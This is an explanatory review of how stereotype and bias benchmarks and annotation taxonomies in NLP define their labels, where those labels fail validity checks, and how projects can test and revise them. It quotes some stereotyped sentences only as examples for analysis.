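- In 33 of about 100 CrowS-Pairs tests, neither sentence was the more stereotyped one in the way the test required. In 12, the supposed stereotype was irrelevant or harmless.
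- In 10 CrowS-Pairs tests, one sentence made little sense, as in "Vince was rich so he had very little money."
- In 39 of the StereoSet tests that offer a choice of words, the groups or attributes were not comparable. One compares an "unemotional" chief executive with a "dirty" one.
- In 49 of the StereoSet tests that offer a choice of sentences, the topics did not match.
- About 30 tests in each sample except Winogender's contained unnatural language.

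The audit's percentages are also rough. The editor recorded only seven problems in Winogender, although the researchers had found fault with about 50 of its 120 tests. Blodgett and colleagues say the editor's counts are probably too low because some problems are easy to overlook. But even by the editor's count, at least a third of the CrowS-Pairs sample had a serious flaw.

The team checked whether each benchmark had a clear definition of a stereotype, without requiring them all to use the same one. This is a low standard, and the benchmarks often did not meet it.

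### Relabelling the old sentences

*Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025) reuses 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Three annotators labeled each sentence on its own, which avoids many of the problems with pairs. They labeled stereotype and bias separately, so a sentence can have one label without the other. For example, a sentence about an Iranian leader's attempt to produce nuclear weapons counts as biased but not as a stereotype.

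Some of the old flaws remain. The annotators labelled "Tigers are violent and predatory on people" as both biased and a stereotype, apparently because the sentence before it mentions Bengali. They gave the same labels to a sentence calling a country a wasteland. Shejole and Bhattacharyya excluded stereotypes about countries and places from StereoDetect, and the same rule would have removed at least the wasteland sentence here.

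Annotators also applied the bias label to text that did not fit its definition. Tomar and colleagues define bias as prejudicial or unfair "discrimination for, or against, a person or group", and their example is a recommendation to hire someone because he is from India. But the annotators gave the same label to "Most Italians are short and have large noses", which is rude but does not treat anyone differently. They agreed less on bias (Fleiss' kappa of 0.62) than on stereotypes (0.77).

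Most of the detectors identified bias better when trained on the bias and stereotype labels together. The average F1 of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, rose from 0.74 to 0.77. Tomar and colleagues conclude that knowing about stereotypes helps a model recognize bias. But the annotators may have relied on stereotypes when they judged bias, which would have made one label predictive of the other. The higher F1 is consistent with both explanations.

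All three annotators were Indian, as Tomar and colleagues acknowledge, while the sentences mostly reflect American stereotypes. The annotators labelled "My friend is Ghanaian. He is good at sports" as neither biased nor a stereotype. Annotators in the United States or Ghana might have disagreed.

### Stereotyping or personalization?

The same behaviour sometimes counts as desirable in one test and as a fault in another. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) reports this in tests of speech models, which can detect a speaker's approximate age and whether the voice sounds male or female. One benchmark rewards a model for tailoring its answers to the speaker's gender, even if nobody asked it to. Another would count the same answers as bias. At least one of these benchmarks lacks discriminant validity, because its score mixes a useful skill with a harmful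 behaviour.

Ambilduke and colleagues distinguish tailoring from stereotyping by whether the user asked for a tailored answer. If a woman asks for a razor recommendation based on her voice, the model should pick the women's razor from two otherwise identical products, but her voice should not lead it to a stereotyped answer when she has not asked for tailoring. The researchers also filtered a spoken version of StereoSet to remove items that did not fit their definition of stereotypical bias.

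Most of the eight models tested recognized speakers' characteristics fairly often but did not tailor their answers well when asked. Yet the models consistently showed stereotypical behaviour towards female and elderly speakers. This persisted when the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript, so much of it probably comes from the underlying text model rather than the voice.

The researchers also calculated the bias score for each group before averaging. If a model prefers the stereotyped answer 70% of the time for women and 30% of the time for men, the average is 50%, which looks balanced. Separate scores reveal the difference between the groups, and anyone reporting a single figure for a text detector should check whether it hides a similar difference.

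Requiring a request is a clear rule, but many people would be less strict. A child who asks why the sky is blue would probably benefit from a simpler answer without having to ask for one.

### Classifying what a sentence does

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different confusion, between what a sentence does and what happens because of it. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, distinguishes the words someone uses, the purpose they serve and their effects. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question, serves as a request, and may or may not lead someone to pass the salt.

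In this scheme, harm is an effect, so an annotator can't observe it in the text. Annotators can judge what a sentence does. Corvi and colleagues define three harmful acts:

- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from other people, and implies that the trait is a mark of really belonging to the group. An example is "Gay men are not very masculine."
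- **Demeaning** sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making the trait a mark of belonging.
- **Erasing** ignores differences that matter socially, for example by denying that bisexual people exist.

Each act has several patterns. Stereotyping, for example, includes prescribing how members of a group should be.

Corvi and colleagues compared their scheme with the definitions used in FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses. Both treat "Women are terrible at math" as a stereotype. FairPrism also treats "Sally is terrible at math" as one, though a weaker one. Corvi and colleagues do not, because the sentence doesn't connect Sally's ability to her sex, and she might simply be bad at math. FairPrism's annotators often disagreed about sentences like the command "Keep your daughters locked up!", which doesn't describe anyone. Corvi and colleagues' scheme classifies it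 as demeaning because it calls for treating young women like children or animals.

This is more precise than the GUS definitions, and Corvi and colleagues expect it to improve agreement. They have not tested whether it does with annotators, who may struggle to decide when a trait is a mark of belonging. Some of the patterns also reflect one side of a political dispute. "Erasing" includes saying that a group should not get special treatment, but people who want the law to ignore race and sex would consider that fair. A project could still use the pattern, but it should state that it has made this choice.

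### Five taxonomies and seven sentences

The table applies five taxonomies to the seven example sentences. The Dutch column uses the label that Vethman and colleagues developed for job advertisements. Many of the entries are judgment calls, which suggests that the definitions leave gaps.

| Sentence | Powers and colleagues (GUS) | Shejole and Bhattacharyya | Tomar and colleagues | Vethman and colleagues | Corvi and colleagues |
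|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are gossips." | All three labels | Stereotype | Stereotype and bias | Outside its scope | Stereotyping, perhaps demeaning |
| "On average, women live longer than men." | Probably generalization | Neutral | Unclear | Outside its scope | Probably none |
| "She was refused promotion because she had a child." | Probably none | Probably neutral | Perhaps bias | Outside its scope | Probably none |
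| "We want a young man for this job." | Unclear | Probably bias | Bias | Suspected discrimination, if in an advertisement | Erasing |
| "She should dress more femininely if she wants promotion." | Perhaps stereotype | Unclear | Probably both | Outside its scope | Stereotyping |
| "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him." | Unclear | Perhaps stereotype | Unclear | Unclear, if in an advertisement | Perhaps erasing |
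| "You are an idiot." | Unfairness | Neutral | Probably neither | Outside its scope | Insult to an individual |

The taxonomies that cover "Women are gossips" all classify it as a stereotype and differ only in what else they record. For example, Tomar and colleagues' annotators tend to label an unflattering stereotype as biased too.

The disagreement about the longevity sentence is over whether a claim about a group's average counts as a stereotype. StereoDetect treats factual statements as neutral unless they overgeneralize. Tomar and colleagues define stereotypes as beliefs about a group's characteristics, which could include a correct belief about lifespan. An explicit rule for hedged statistical claims would settle the disagreement.

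Annotators disagree about the refused promotion because the text reports an act. An annotator who defines bias as discrimination might label the event, while one who looks for biased wording would find none. Neither is mistaken, because they are labelling different things.

Several taxonomies classify the request for a young man as a problem but give the problem different names. Corvi and colleagues place exclusion under erasing, although the request doesn't deny that women exist. GUS has no label for exclusion, so an annotator could only mark "young man" as a generalization or look for a hidden stereotype.

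Corvi and colleagues explicitly include prescriptions, which settles the advice to dress more femininely. StereoDetect leaves it unclear.

Annotators using different taxonomies may even disagree about which group the sentence about the programmer targets. An annotator using StereoDetect, which covers professions, could see a stereotype about programmers and their laptops, while someone looking for erasing would notice that "his" leaves out women. Recording the target group would at least show this disagreement.

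Corvi and colleagues would treat "You are an idiot" as harm to an individual, which they keep separate from harm to a social group. The GUS label for unfairness does not separate the two.

### How to test a label

A project can test its labels before it trains a detector, and most of the tests need only a few hundred sentences.

A sensible first test is to have two or three psychologists apply the definition in the label's cited source to about 200 sentences, including borderline ones. They should not see the annotators' guidelines, because the purpose is to find out whether the guidelines changed the concept. Researchers can then compare the psychologists' answers with the annotators' and read every sentence on which they differ. If the label has no cited source, the psychologists can say what they would call the sentences that were given that label.

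The next test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one element.

| Element | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Women live longer than men." | "On average, women live longer than men." | The claim changes from a generic to a hedged statistic. |
| Quotation | "Women are gossips." | "My uncle says women are gossips." | Both contain a stereotype, but only the first writer clearly endorses it. |
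| Group | "Women are gossips." | "Those two are gossips." | Only the first contains a stereotype. |
| Endorsement | "They refused to promote her because she had a child." | "They rightly refused to promote her because she had a child." | Both report unequal treatment, and the second also defends it. |

A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A detector that flagged every sentence with the word "gossips" would label half of the sentences in the "group" row correctly but would get none of the pairs right. About 50 pairs for each element are enough for a rough result. If a detector gets 40 of 50 right, its true rate is probably between about 70% and 90%.

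Some test pairs should differ only in the group they name. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) matched 43 measures of bias to five kinds of harm and found that many measures covered several. It distinguishes stereotyping from disparagement, which treats a group as less valuable. A disparaging sentence such as "They are the worst kind of people" can be said of any group, but a stereotype is tied to a particular one. If a detector labels "Plumbers are the worst kind of people" a stereotype, it is probably responding to the contempt.

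The test set also needs harmless sentences that mention a group. Powers and colleagues tried one on a small language model: "The women in the office discussed future improvements for the department." The model found no bias, which seems correct, but the paper lists the answer as a failure to recognize a neutral sentence. Powers and colleagues also expect models to flag "Black programmers created this software" because it mentions race unnecessarily, but it is hard to tell which of the three GUS definitions covers unnecessary mentions of race. Sentences like these are most useful if researchers write down the right answer and the reason for it before testing.

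Researchers should also compare a stereotype label with a measure of offensiveness. Some correlation is normal, since many stereotypes are insulting, but it should not be close to perfect. Suppose a test set has 25 insulting stereotypes, 25 polite stereotypes, 25 insults without a stereotype and 25 harmless sentences. A detector flags all the insulting stereotypes, 5 of the polite ones, 20 of the other insults and none of the harmless sentences. Its flags correlate 0.80 with offensiveness and only 0.20 with stereotypes, so it mainly detects insults. The same detector would have scored perfectly on a test set containing only insulting stereotypes and harmless sentences.

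Annotators should come from several cultures, with at least three from each, so that researchers can compare agreement within and between cultures. If Nigerian annotators agree with each other and Dutch annotators agree with each other, but the two groups differ, the labels should include both answers, because a majority vote would just give the answer of whichever country had more annotators.

A lawyer needs to review any label with a legal name, such as "discrimination" or "hostile work environment". The lawyer should name the law and the country, and then mark for each of about 50 sentences whether the text alone is enough to decide if the label applies. If the text is nearly always not enough, the label should be renamed.

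Reporting which tests could not be run is also useful because it shows readers which claims still lack evidence. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which presents a measure of gender bias in search rankings, covers the same seven kinds of validity and says that testing predictive validity would require a user study.

### A new definition, a new name or a narrower claim

The right correction depends on how a label fails.

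- If experts and annotators can't decide whether ordinary cases count, or the label misses part of the concept, it needs a **new definition**. The GUS label for stereotypes has a circular definition, and StereoDetect's definition doesn't clearly include prescriptions.
- If annotators apply a label consistently but experts would call the result something else, it needs a **new name**. GUS's "unfairness" is the clearest case.
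- If a label works only for some countries, groups or types of text, it needs a **narrower claim**, such as "stereotypes about women that American annotators recognize in news articles".

If the annotators pass these tests and only the detector fails, the definition can stay. The detector needs better training data, probably including the kinds of pairs it got wrong. If a label has several problems, revising its definition should come first, because the other tests have to be repeated after the definition changes.

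### When imperfect labels are still useful

Developers can reasonably reply that they need labels now and that no label will pass every test. *LLM BiasScope* adopts the GUS labels because they suit short chatbot answers better than categories designed for news articles, and because they resemble the harms people most often want to inspect. The tool only highlights words for a person to review, and labels can help with that without matching a theory of discrimination.

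The reply is strongest for editing, where a writer who sees "gossips" highlighted can change it or leave it, and a false alarm wastes a few seconds. A page without highlights may still be biased, since the GUS detector missed about half of the words labelled unfair even in its own test data.

An audit that compares chatbots needs a detector whose errors are similar across them. Suppose one chatbot produces 100 insulting words about groups and another produces 200. If a detector finds half of each, it reports 50 and 100, and the comparison is correct even though the totals are wrong. But if the second chatbot's insults are subtler and the detector finds only a fifth of them, it reports 50 and 40, and the worse chatbot looks better. *LLM BiasScope* supports its choice of detector with the F1 score that Powers and colleagues reported on generated sentences. An auditor can't tell from that score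 whether the errors are similar across chatbots, but can check by reading a random sample of unflagged answers from each one.

Imperfect labels are good enough when a person reads the flagged text in context, mistakes are easy to correct, and nobody draws a conclusion from the label's name alone. They do not justify automatically deleting posts, disciplining an employee or certifying that a company complies with discrimination law.
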